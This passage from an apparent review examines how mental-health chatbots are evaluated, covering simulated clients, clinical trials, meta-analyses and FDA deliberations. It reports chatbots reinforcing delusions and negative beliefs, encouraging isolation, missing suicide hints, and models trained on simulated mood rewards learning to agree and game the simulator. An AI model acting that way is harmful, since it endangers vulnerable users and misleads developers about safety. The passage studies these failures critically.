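| CRISPERS-14B | 21.16 | 31.48 | +10.32 | 34.08 | 19.08 | −15.00 |
| GPT-4o | 22.96 | 29.04 | +6.08 | 33.96 | 21.70 | −12.26 |
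| Emohaa | 23.04 | 28.19 | +5.15 | 34.23 | 23.03 | −11.20 |

With CRISPERS-14B, positive affect rose by 49 per cent and negative affect fell by 44 per cent. Both changes were significantly larger than with GPT-4o or Emohaa. Zhou and colleagues call the groups that used those two chatbots "control groups", but they are active comparators. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that CRISPERS-14B improved mood more than the other two did, but it can't show how much any of the three helped, because no group went without a chatbot or had a neutral chat.

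CRISPERS-14B's lead over GPT-4o on positive affect may be smaller than it looks. Its users gained 4.24 points more than GPT-4o's, but they started 1.80 points lower, so their final average was only 2.44 points higher. Adjusting for the starting scores would usually give an estimate between 2.44 and 4.24 points. For negative affect, the starting scores were almost equal, so the two comparisons give similar differences (2.62 and 2.74 points).

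Some participants also appear to be missing from the published averages. Three equal groups would have 30 people each, but nine of the twelve averages are not multiples of 1/30. Apart from a small rounding discrepancy, the averages and percentages fit groups of 25 for CRISPERS-14B, 27 for GPT-4o and 26 for Emohaa. These groups total 78 people, 12 fewer than the 90 who took part. If those 12 left because the conversation wasn't helping, the results are too favourable.

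The results for GPT-4o allow a rough comparison with a simulated test. In *Steering the Compass*, GPT-4o counselled 20 simulated clients whose starting scores were close to those of Zhou and colleagues' volunteers:

| GPT-4o as counsellor | Positive affect | Negative affect |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated clients | 20.4 to 29.7 (+9.3) | 34.9 to 21.0 (−13.9) |
| People | 23.0 to 29.0 (+6.1) | 34.0 to 21.7 (−12.3) |

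The simulated clients improved slightly more than the volunteers. This is the best sign so far that simulated changes can be about the right size, at least for a single conversation. However, it is only one comparison, between two experiments that used different prompts and problems. The similar totals could also have different causes. A simulated client may improve because the model playing it is agreeable, while some of the volunteers' improvement would be regression to the mean if Zhou and colleagues chose them for their high negative scores and used the same scores as the baseline.

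The timing of the two questionnaires can also exaggerate a change, as it may have done in *CyberSelf* (2026). This virtual-reality system reverses the usual roles, much as MIND does. A language model speaks as the user's double and describes the user's problem, and the user gives the advice. In the main experiment, 24 people tried three versions: text only, text with a copy of their own voice, and both with an avatar that looked like them. Before the first questionnaire, the researchers asked participants to immerse themselves in the negative emotions until they felt them clearly. Participants could then end the conversation once their distress had eased, and they filled in the second questionnaire immediately afterwards.

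Mood, anxiety, hope and resilience all improved on scales other than PANAS, usually most with the avatar. But every version included a conversation with a language model, and there was no untreated group. Some participants might have calmed down just as much by sitting quietly in the headset. People who stop when they feel better will also tend to have better scores at the end.

Scores for simulator sickness, the discomfort that virtual reality can cause, also improved. The researchers think the avatar may have made people more comfortable. Alternatively, people who have just put themselves in a bad mood may report more discomfort of every kind, and less once the mood passes. In a second experiment, 12 people had four weekly sessions with the full avatar, and their post-session scores generally rose from week to week. That experiment had no comparison group, and the researchers describe its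 trends as preliminary.

### Symptoms over several weeks

Clinical trials measure longer-lasting change, since a person might feel calmer after an evening's conversation and be just as depressed a week later. Participants use a chatbot for several weeks and report their symptoms on questionnaires such as the PHQ-9, which covers the past two weeks.

The best-known trial tested Therabot, a chatbot developed from expert therapist-patient dialogues based on CBT. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. Therabot users received daily prompts for four weeks and kept access for another four. They spent about six hours with it on average, far longer than any simulated session would represent. For all three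 conditions, symptoms had fallen more among Therabot users than in the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks.

Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51 per cent for depression, 31 per cent for anxiety and 19 per cent for eating-disorder concerns. These figures cover Therabot's users and don't subtract any improvement in the waiting-list group. A waiting list doesn't control for company, attention or the hope of getting better, and Heinz and colleagues recommend an active control for future trials. Staff intervened over safety concerns 15 times and corrected inappropriate replies 13 times, so the trial tested a chatbot under human supervision.

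Two 2026 trials used more demanding comparisons. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, a specialised therapy chatbot, with ordinary ChatGPT and with a group that only filled in questionnaires. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) tested the researchers' own app, Limbic Care, against a digital workbook with the same CBT exercises. The effect sizes below (d) are differences between groups in standard deviations, and a negative number means fewer symptoms in the first group.

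| Trial | Comparison | People | Length | Depression (PHQ-9) | Anxiety (GAD-7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind against questionnaires only | 44 and 43 | 3 weeks | d = −0.47 | d = −0.37, not significant |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatGPT against questionnaires only | 60 and 43 | 3 weeks | d = −0.44 | d = −0.27, not significant |
| Kuta and colleagues | ChatMind against ChatGPT | 44 and 60 | 3 weeks | d = 0.03, not significant | d = −0.11, not significant |
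| McFadyen and colleagues | Limbic Care against workbook | 322 and 209 | 6 weeks | Similar in both groups | Similar in both groups |

Both chatbots in the first trial, ChatGPT and the specialised ChatMind, reduced depression moderately on the PHQ-9, and ChatMind had no clear advantage. Tests with simulated clients show a similar pattern, with general-purpose models producing most of the improvement. However, the trial was a pilot, too small to rule out a modest difference between the chatbots. Its result also depends on the questionnaire, since the effects on a second depression scale were smaller (−0.25 for ChatMind and −0.12 for ChatGPT) and not significant.

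Limbic Care's users opened the app 2.4 times as often as the other group opened the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long with it, but their symptoms did not improve more. Simulated tests that count longer conversations as a success, as *DiaCBT* does, may therefore mislead, since people can spend much more time with a chatbot without getting more benefit. In an exploratory analysis, anxiety fell more among people who used the app's guided sessions, but they had chosen to use them and may have been more motivated from the start.

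Average effects are modest in meta-analyses of these trials. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials of generative chatbots. Depression fell by 0.21 standard deviations more than in the comparison groups (95 per cent interval 0.02 to 0.41), but a more cautious calculation gave an interval that included zero. The effect on anxiety (0.14) was not significant. Fourteen of the trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, a separate meta-analysis, reports that CBT chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies and had practically no effect on anxiety (0.03) across eight.

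Longer use doesn't guarantee a larger effect. In *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, Yesil (2026) reports that a year of access to a generative chatbot did not reduce anxiety or depression in new and expectant mothers.

In the meta-analysis of 20 trials, negative affect improved moderately, but positive affect did not improve significantly. In simulated tests, positive affect on PANAS usually rises clearly, and it is the score on which new systems most often outperform the systems they are compared with. Zhou and colleagues' volunteers did gain positive affect, so timing may explain the difference. People may feel more determined or inspired at the end of a good conversation and lose that feeling within days. Alternatively, simulated clients may express more enthusiasm than people would. A trial could distinguish these explanations by asking people to complete PANAS after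 the conversation, the next day and a week later.

The changes in Zhou and colleagues' trial are hard to compare with these effects. Their GPT-4o group improved by 12.3 points on negative affect, or 1.3 standard deviations, using the standard deviation of 9.2 from Watson and colleagues' psychiatric inpatients. CRISPERS-14B's advantage over GPT-4o was 2.7 points, or 0.3 standard deviations. The GPT-4o group's improvement is a raw change over one conversation, so comparing it with the 0.2 to 0.5 found in trials lasting weeks can't show that a single chat works better. CRISPERS-14B's advantage is at least a difference between groups, but it compares two chatbots and measures mood over minutes.

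### Expectation and the wish to please

Participants' questionnaire scores can improve for reasons other than the counselling. Someone who expects a chatbot to help may really feel better because of that expectation rather than the chatbot's method. Someone who guesses what the researchers hope to find may give better ratings out of politeness, without feeling any different. Comparing scores from before and after the conversation doesn't separate these effects from the effect of the counselling.

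The studies gave participants many hints that they were expected to improve. Zhou and colleagues told theirs that the model was designed to ease negative emotions. The HealMe researchers described their volunteers as "genuinely interested" in the project. A psychologist told these volunteers that there were no right or wrong answers, which may have reduced the pressure to report an improvement but is unlikely to have removed it. People who complete the same questionnaire twice within an hour can also remember their first answers and adjust the second set to show progress.

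Expectation can distort a controlled trial too. Participants in the trials by Kuta and colleagues and by McFadyen and colleagues knew which group they were in. A person who signed up to try a therapy app but gets only questionnaires may be disappointed and report more symptoms, which makes the app look more effective. The waiting-list control in the Therabot trial has the same weakness.

Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable when participants don't know which one they are using. CRISP and *Reframe Your Life Story* hid the models' names, so participants' hope and politeness should have raised every group's scores by similar amounts. This makes CRISPERS-14B's lead over GPT-4o more trustworthy than either chatbot's change from baseline. Hiding the names doesn't fully prevent bias, because a participant may notice that one chatbot seems more professional and expect more from it.

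People's hopes about treatment can bias their scores. Simulated clients have no such hopes, but they tend to be agreeable, which may bias their scores in the same direction. If so, similar changes in the two groups could partly reflect these biases. Human scores are still the better test because people have a real mood to report.

A fairer comparison group would talk with an ordinary chatbot and have the same expectations of it as the treatment group has of the counselling system. Kuta and colleagues came fairly close to this by asking the ChatGPT group to talk to it about whatever was bothering them, as if it were a therapy chatbot. In that group, 62 per cent completed all their sessions, compared with 39 per cent of ChatMind's users, and depression scores fell by about as much in both groups.

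## Safety risks the score changes can miss

A counselling system can improve its clients' average mood scores and still be dangerous for some of them. PANAS doesn't measure whether clients' beliefs are true, whether clients plan to harm themselves, or how they live between conversations.

Suppose a client believes that television presenters are sending him messages about a special mission. A chatbot that agrees may leave him feeling more excited, inspired, proud and determined, which all count towards positive affect on the questionnaire. It would then score better than a chatbot that gently questions the belief and leaves him irritable and upset.

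Score changes can also miss suicidal intent. A client might hint at a suicide plan, thank the chatbot for listening and say goodnight. A judge model that rates the warm goodbye will record an improvement, although the chatbot never asked about the hint. Dependence can also be missed, and it takes longer to develop. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening instead of ringing a friend could score better after every session while becoming more isolated. Most simulated clients have no life outside the session, so this isolation can't show up in the test.

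### Harm to a few clients, and distress that helps

An average that hides clients who get worse can also favour the system that harms them. Imagine two systems that each talk with the same 100 clients:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Clients whose negative affect falls | 90, by 8 points each | 100, by 5 points each |
| Clients whose negative affect rises | 10, by 12 points each | None |
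| Average change | (90 × −8 + 10 × 12) ÷ 100 = −6 | −5 |

System A has the better average. The changes in its clients' scores have a standard deviation of 6, and the 95 per cent interval for the mean change, −7.2 to −4.8, excludes zero. Testing more clients would narrow the interval but would not reveal the ten who got worse.

If those ten clients had something in common, such as delusions, separate results for each type of client would reveal the problem. But this works only if the test includes such clients. The CACTUS profiles start from everyday negative thoughts, so a system could do well on them without being tested on a client who is losing touch with reality.

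Average scores can also miss harm when clients leave early. If three clients have negative affect scores of 40, 35 and 20, the average is 31.7. If the most distressed client leaves before completing the second questionnaire, the average falls to 27.5 even though nobody feels better.

Conversely, a rise in distress does not always indicate harm. Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* that painful memories and temporary hopelessness can be a necessary part of therapy. Dana might end a useful session more afraid than she began because she has decided to tell her parents about her job. MAGneT's lower mood scores with reluctant clients may have a similar explanation. A developer who rejected every system that raised distress would favour systems that avoid difficult subjects.

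To tell useful distress from harm, an evaluator has to look at what the counsellor did and what happens to the client later. The line is unclear even with human therapists. Steenstra and colleagues cite estimates of adverse events in therapy that range from 3 per cent to more than 50 per cent, depending on how the events are defined and assessed.

### EmoAgent and simulated users who get worse

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) designed *EmoAgent* to look for deterioration. They tested four characters on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with fictional personas, so their results aren't about counselling systems. The characters were a possessive demon, a sadistic villain called Sukuna, a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov, and the Joker.

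GPT-4o played users with depression, delusions or psychosis, using cognitive diagrams from Patient-Ψ. Each user completed a clinical scale before and after a ten-round chat. For each disorder, every character had eight conversations with each of three users, making 24, in each of two dialogue styles. Meow is quick and witty, while Roar combines fast replies with more strategic reasoning. The main result is a simple proportion:

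deterioration rate = conversations with a worse score afterwards ÷ all conversations

| Disorder | Scale | Meow, average (range across characters) | Roar, average (range across characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | PHQ-9 | 34.4% (25.0–50.0%) | 44.8% (20.8–100%) |
| Delusion | Peters et al. Delusions Inventory | 91.7% (75.0–100%) | 94.8% (91.7–100%) |
| Psychosis | Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale | 47.9% (33.3–58.3%) | 39.6% (25.0–58.3%) |

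Unlike an average, this rate doesn't let one user's improvement cancel out another's decline. But it counts a one-point rise the same as a ten-point rise. Alex Volkov in the Roar style made depression scores worse in all 24 conversations, but only seven (29.2 per cent) had a rise of five points or more, the usual threshold for a clinically meaningful change.

Qiu and colleagues report no control condition, so some of the deterioration could come from the procedure. The second assessment takes the chat history into account, and a user who has just spent ten rounds on a topic chosen to fit their delusion may well report being more preoccupied with that topic. This could explain why the delusion scores got worse with nearly every character. The PHQ-9 covers the previous two weeks, which a short chat can't change. A separate model also steered the conversations towards sensitive subjects, so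 the rates reflect a stress test rather than typical use.

In the Roar style, depression scores worsened in 20.8 per cent of conversations with the demon character and in all of those with the character Alex Volkov. The simulated users and the procedure were the same, so the characters' behaviour probably accounts for much of the difference. In GPT-4o's analysis of the conversations that ended badly, the characters often reinforced users' negative beliefs about themselves and encouraged them to withdraw from other people.

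The researchers also built a safeguard called EmoGuard, which checks the chat every three turns for distress and distorted thinking, then sends the character advice on how to reply. When the character was Alex Volkov in the Roar style, the share of conversations in which depression scores rose by at least five points fell from 9.4 per cent to zero with EmoGuard.

The starting figure of 9.4 per cent conflicts with the 29.2 per cent that Qiu and colleagues give elsewhere for the same character and style. It also cannot be a share of 24 conversations, since two would be 8.3 per cent and three would be 12.5 per cent. The result is less convincing if the lower figure is correct. If the safeguard did nothing, a new set of 24 conversations would have about a 9 per cent chance of containing no severe case at a true rate of 9.4 per cent (0.906²⁴), compared with less than 0.1 per cent at a true rate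 of 29.2 per cent.

In a further experiment, where GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini played the characters, the first version of EmoGuard reduced deterioration only moderately. Deterioration rates fell by more than half only after the researchers revised EmoGuard using feedback from bad conversations. They tested it only in the simulator they had used to develop it. They warn against applying the simulated users' results to people, writing that "no risk inference or real-world generalization is possible or intended".

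### Four weeks with simulated patients

Steenstra and colleagues tried to detect harm that appears after a conversation ends. They simulated 15 patients with alcohol use disorder, combining five types of drinker from a large American survey with three levels of readiness to change. Each patient could have up to four weekly sessions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro played the patients. After each message from the counsellor, it worked out what this meant to the patient and updated ten ratings from 1 to 5, including hopelessness, craving and confidence in staying sober. It then explained the change, chose how the patient would cope with the emotion and wrote the patient's reply. After each session, a model wrote a diary of the patient's next week and decided whether anything harmful had happened, such as a relapse, a damaged relationship or a suicide attempt. It also recorded how much the patient blamed the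 counsellor.

The researchers compared six conditions:

- ChatGPT with almost no instructions
- ChatGPT with a prompt for motivational interviewing
- Gemini with the same motivational interviewing prompt
- Character.AI's popular "Psychologist" persona
- a self-help booklet about drinking, which the patient read in sections
- a deliberately harmful chatbot, under instructions to shame patients and show no empathy

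Each condition had 30 simulated courses of treatment, with the more common types of drinker appearing more often. That would have made 720 sessions, but only 369 took place because simulated patients dropped out or died by suicide.

The harmful chatbot served as a positive control. All its patients left after the first session, and it had more adverse outcomes than the other chatbots, so the method can detect gross malpractice. However, it recorded fewer self-harm crises than the others, and the researchers think its patients left before they could express one. Counting only crises during sessions would therefore have made the harmful chatbot look safer than the others.

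These are the totals for the other five conditions. The recovery score comes from a questionnaire that the simulated patients completed before each session.

| Condition | Adverse outcomes | Severe psychological crises | Suicides | Recovery score over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, minimal prompt | 217 | 7 | 3 | Improved |
| Gemini, motivational interviewing | 262 | 2 | 1 | Improved |
| Character.AI "Psychologist" | 268 | 13 | 4 | No clear change |
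| ChatGPT, motivational interviewing | 362 | 12 | 1 | No clear change |
| Booklet | 489 | 4 | 4 | Declined |

ChatGPT with minimal instructions had the fewest adverse outcomes, and its patients' recovery scores improved, but three of its 30 simulated courses ended in suicide. With the motivational interviewing prompt, ChatGPT had two thirds more adverse outcomes but only one suicide. There were too few suicides to show a real difference between conditions, but a developer who looked only at recovery scores, or only at total adverse outcomes, would have missed the suicides entirely.

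Steenstra and colleagues suggest that playing a therapist may override some of a model's general safety training, but they didn't test this. The therapy prompt was meant to help, and it did make ChatGPT more likely to assess a patient's risk, which the prompt included a specific instruction to do. ChatGPT tried to calm a crisis about as often with the prompt as without it.

The booklet's total of about 16 adverse outcomes per course, or at least four a week, is hard to believe and casts doubt on the absolute numbers. A model that has to consider ten kinds of harm after every session may report too many. The totals also don't adjust for how many weeks each patient stayed. Professionals who tried the researchers' results dashboard wanted the same figures for human therapists, because they couldn't tell whether the rates were high for people with this disorder.

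The transcripts are better evidence than the totals. Character.AI's persona repeatedly built on patients' bleak metaphors. When one patient described depression as a flooded mine, the chatbot kept suggesting ways through the tunnels until the patient claimed to have no body left. When another spoke of a "torture machine", it replied that this machine and the one keeping the patient alive were both part of the patient's mind. The researchers call this co-rumination, or going over a problem repeatedly without moving towards a solution. They warn that such replies could score as empathetic on standard measures.

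Simulated patients also rated the Character.AI persona highly. One clinician who saw the results recalled a similar pattern from early in their own career, when clients liked them but did poorly.

Other clinicians had doubts about the simulated patients. Six professionals and three graduate students read 30 first sessions and rated realism 3.77 out of 5 on average. They were most convinced by the diaries and adverse events (4.27) and least convinced that the patient could pass for a real one (3.47). One compared a patient's language to "a dramatic Disney movie". Another described two AI systems stuck in an argument about metaphors. Some patients who were supposed to be ready for change sounded hopeless.

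The complaint about metaphors matters because the most alarming transcripts consist largely of them. If people rarely talk like this, the simulated patient may have helped create the spiral, though one clinician thought such language was realistic for people with psychosis. Steenstra and colleagues argue that realism is secondary here, because a chatbot that goes along with a simulated delusion could do the same with a person. That is a good argument that the failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur, because a patient who constantly speaks in metaphors gives the chatbot unusually many chances to fail.

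### What counsellors noticed and the scales did not measure

Yang and colleagues had eight counsellors play difficult clients based on cases from their own practice, though the distress was still acted. Each counsellor talked with three Chinese systems for up to 100 turns without knowing which systems they were, then rated them on ten scales and gave an interview of about 45 minutes.

In the interviews, the counsellors described four main failures:

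- Systems often missed indirect signs of risk, treating them as ordinary distress or a casual goodbye.
- They took metaphors literally and recognised only surface emotions, missing grievances or unmet needs.
- They offered brief sympathy followed by advice, before finding out enough about the problem.
- They repeated stock phrases and agreed too much, which could strengthen a one-sided view of a conflict.

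The rating scales would not necessarily reveal a missed warning. The "Safety" scale measures whether the system respects the client's boundaries and avoids pressure, so a chatbot that politely says goodnight to someone hinting at suicide could earn full marks. EmoLLM scored 4.00 out of 5 for safety and Doubao scored 4.33, each system's highest rating on any scale. The interview findings show that a high score on this scale is no evidence that a system recognises risk, but they cover the systems as a group, so they don't show that either of these two missed a particular warning.

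Yang and colleagues added four scales to cover what the counsellors felt was missing. These measure deep emotional understanding, guided exploration, balanced support and whether the support is specific to the client. The balanced-support scale penalises excessive agreement, which a mood score might reward. None of the four directly measures whether a system detects a crisis.

The researchers then used DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate a difficult client and tested 17 systems with it. They left out explicit high-risk requests because of the safety controls on language models, and they state that their framework doesn't evaluate crisis intervention. The larger test therefore doesn't check for the most dangerous failure seen in the interviews.

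With these clients, mood improvement scores were close to the minimum of 1. EmoLLM scored 1.00 and GPT-5.4, the best system overall, scored 1.52. In the published example, EmoLLM kept recommending patience, relaxation and better communication after the client called such advice impractical. GPT-5.4 changed its approach when the client rejected its first question.

The low mood scores partly reflect how the simulator works. At each turn, there is a 30 per cent chance that the client's emotion has to become more negative or resistant, whatever the counsellor writes. Over 20 turns, that would happen about six times. Adding only this volatility to an otherwise ordinary client cut SoulChat2.0's score for mood improvement from 3.24 to 1.10. Built-in deterioration can therefore lower mood scores artificially, the opposite of the bias that over-cooperative clients introduce.

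### Training on simulated emotions

The risk grows when developers use simulated emotion scores to train a system as well as to test it. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that scored well. If agreement reliably cheers up the simulated client, the model will learn to agree, and its scores will keep rising even if real people would find the replies empty or some would be harmed by them. The developer can't detect this problem with the same simulator, because the model has learned to do well on it.

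*MICA*, by Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), trains models on a score of this general kind, though not on PANAS. One language model plays a user and another judges how far each reply meets three needs: to be understood (cognitive empathy), to have one's feelings acknowledged (affective empathy) and to receive active support (proactive empathy). The remaining needs are x, y and z, and zero means that a need has been met. The distance from full support and the reward for reply t are:

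distance = √(x² + y² + z²)

rewardₜ = distance before the reply − distance after it

Suppose Dana's remaining needs are 2, 6 and 3, so the distance is √(4 + 36 + 9) = 7. A warm but vague reply lowers her need for acknowledgement from 6 to 4 but raises her need for active support from 3 to 4. The new distance is √(4 + 16 + 16) = 6, so the reply gets a reward of 1. MICA also credits each reply for progress later in the conversation, so a question that helps several turns afterwards can still get a reward.

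This approach is more sophisticated than rewarding the system when the client is cheerful, because comfort alone receives a lower reward when the client wants something else. But the client's needs are simulated, and a judge model decides whether a reply has met them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the trained models on EMPA, the benchmark they had adapted into the training environment, and on two other tests of emotional intelligence:

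| Model | EMPA | EQ-Bench | EmoBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 to 58.2 (+42.5) | 54.5 to 55.8 (+1.3) | 51.5 to 54.2 (+2.7) |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 to 41.5 (+28.2) | 71.2 to 74.5 (+3.3) | 49.0 to 53.0 (+4.0) |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 to 84.2 (+15.3) | 74.0 to 75.7 (+1.7) | 56.5 to 58.2 (+1.7) |

The models may have gained much more on EMPA because they learned to please its simulated users, or because they became better at long supportive conversations, which the other two benchmarks barely test. The small gains on those benchmarks suggest that at least some of the improvement is general.

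Zhang and colleagues also repeated the training with three different judge models, and the final EMPA scores for any one trained model differed by at most 2.7 points. This suggests that the models hadn't only learned one judge's preferences. However, the judges largely agreed about which replies were good, and swapping them wouldn't reveal a bias they all shared, such as overvaluing validation. The researchers didn't test the trained models with people or check for agreement with delusions, so it's still unclear whether the models learned such a bias.

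Yang and colleagues cite related evidence from a 2026 paper in *Nature*, in which Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher report that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more inclined to agree with users.

The choice of simulated clients can also change what a model learns. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Qwen model on conversations between GPT-5.4 and simulated clients. Training on cooperative clients left the model's safety score with difficult clients at 3.50, while training on difficult clients raised it to 4.00. The model was trained on example replies, with no emotion score as a reward. The difficult clients in the test came from the same simulator as those in the training data.

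One direct check is to train a model with one simulator, then test it with a different client model, a different judge and human participants. The test should include clients for whom agreement is the wrong response. If simulated mood rose during training while performance with those clients fell, the model would be learning to raise the simulator's mood scores at the expense of safety.

### The evidence regulators have asked for

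The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if it is intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition. An app that offers only general wellness support may fall outside these rules or face little enforcement. Many emotional-support chatbots could therefore reach the public without any review of the evidence behind them.

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. It considered an imaginary chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression who had refused therapy. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) lists the evidence that the members wanted before such a product reached the market:

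- outcome measures suited to the condition, including patients' own reports
- participants who resemble the patients who would use it
- analysis of adverse events and false negatives, which would include crises that the chatbot fails to notice
- a better comparison than a waiting list

A PANAS score at the end of one simulated session provides almost no evidence on the concerns the committee raised. The committee wanted independent investigators to run high-quality trials over a substantial period for versions that would be sold without a prescription or would diagnose depression themselves. Members were more comfortable with treating mild symptoms than moderate or severe depression. They also raised the risk of unhealthy attachment to a chatbot, and suggested that a device might monitor and limit screen time.

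The FDA asked whether benchmarks or "model-based evaluation" could be alternative ways to demonstrate benefits and risks. Its summary contains no answer, so developers cannot cite it to justify replacing a clinical trial with simulated clients.

According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), two presenters from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted developers to let outside researchers, clinicians and patients use their systems to simulate crises. One said their simulated personas were for testing extreme cases in a laboratory without using patients' data. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association called for stronger evidence before and after release, and for a public list of FDA-cleared products. Speakers from two consumer and health-research groups wanted rigorous clinical trials. A psychologist from Slingshot AI,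 which makes the support chatbot Ash, argued that existing rules were enough for low-risk wellness products.

These recommendations were not binding. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices of all kinds, asking for views on risk assessment, evaluation before release and monitoring afterwards. Its approach to risk considers how independently a device acts and how serious a mistake would be, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber, a business lobby, supports that approach but wants refinements. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

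At the November 2025 meeting, the FDA said that it had authorised more than 1,200 devices with AI, none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition. *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status page from an app maker, reports that this was still the case in late September 2026, when the list had grown to 1,614 devices.

### Using simulated results before release

Simulated clients are most useful for finding reasons not to release a system. If a chatbot encourages a simulated client's delusion or ignores a clear statement of suicidal intent, the developer has found a fault without exposing a real person to it. A clinician can judge the reply from the transcript, even if the client is somewhat unrealistic. Developers can rerun the case after every update, since a change that improves one kind of reply may make another worse.

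Developers can also reasonably use simulated results to decide which version of a system to study with people. A version that performs badly with several kinds of simulated client is a poor candidate for a trial. To inform this choice, developers should report crisis handling, agreement with clients' false beliefs and early departures separately from mood scores, and have clinicians read the worst conversations.

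A system that makes no dangerous errors in testing may still make them in use. If it handles 450 independent simulated crises without a dangerous error, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on its error rate is about 3 ÷ 450, or 0.67 per cent. At that rate, a million such conversations would include more than 6,000 dangerous errors. The limit also applies only to crises like the simulated ones, and people may express suicidal thoughts in ways that the designers didn't include.

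Simulated deterioration rates depend heavily on the simulator, so they aren't a reliable estimate of how many people a chatbot will harm. A rise in simulated mood isn't evidence that the chatbot treats depression, and it doesn't justify skipping human trials or monitoring after release. Steenstra and colleagues describe their method as a pre-clinical check, not sufficient proof of safety. They also warn that companies could cite automated tests in advertising or legal disputes to claim a level of safety that the tests haven't established.
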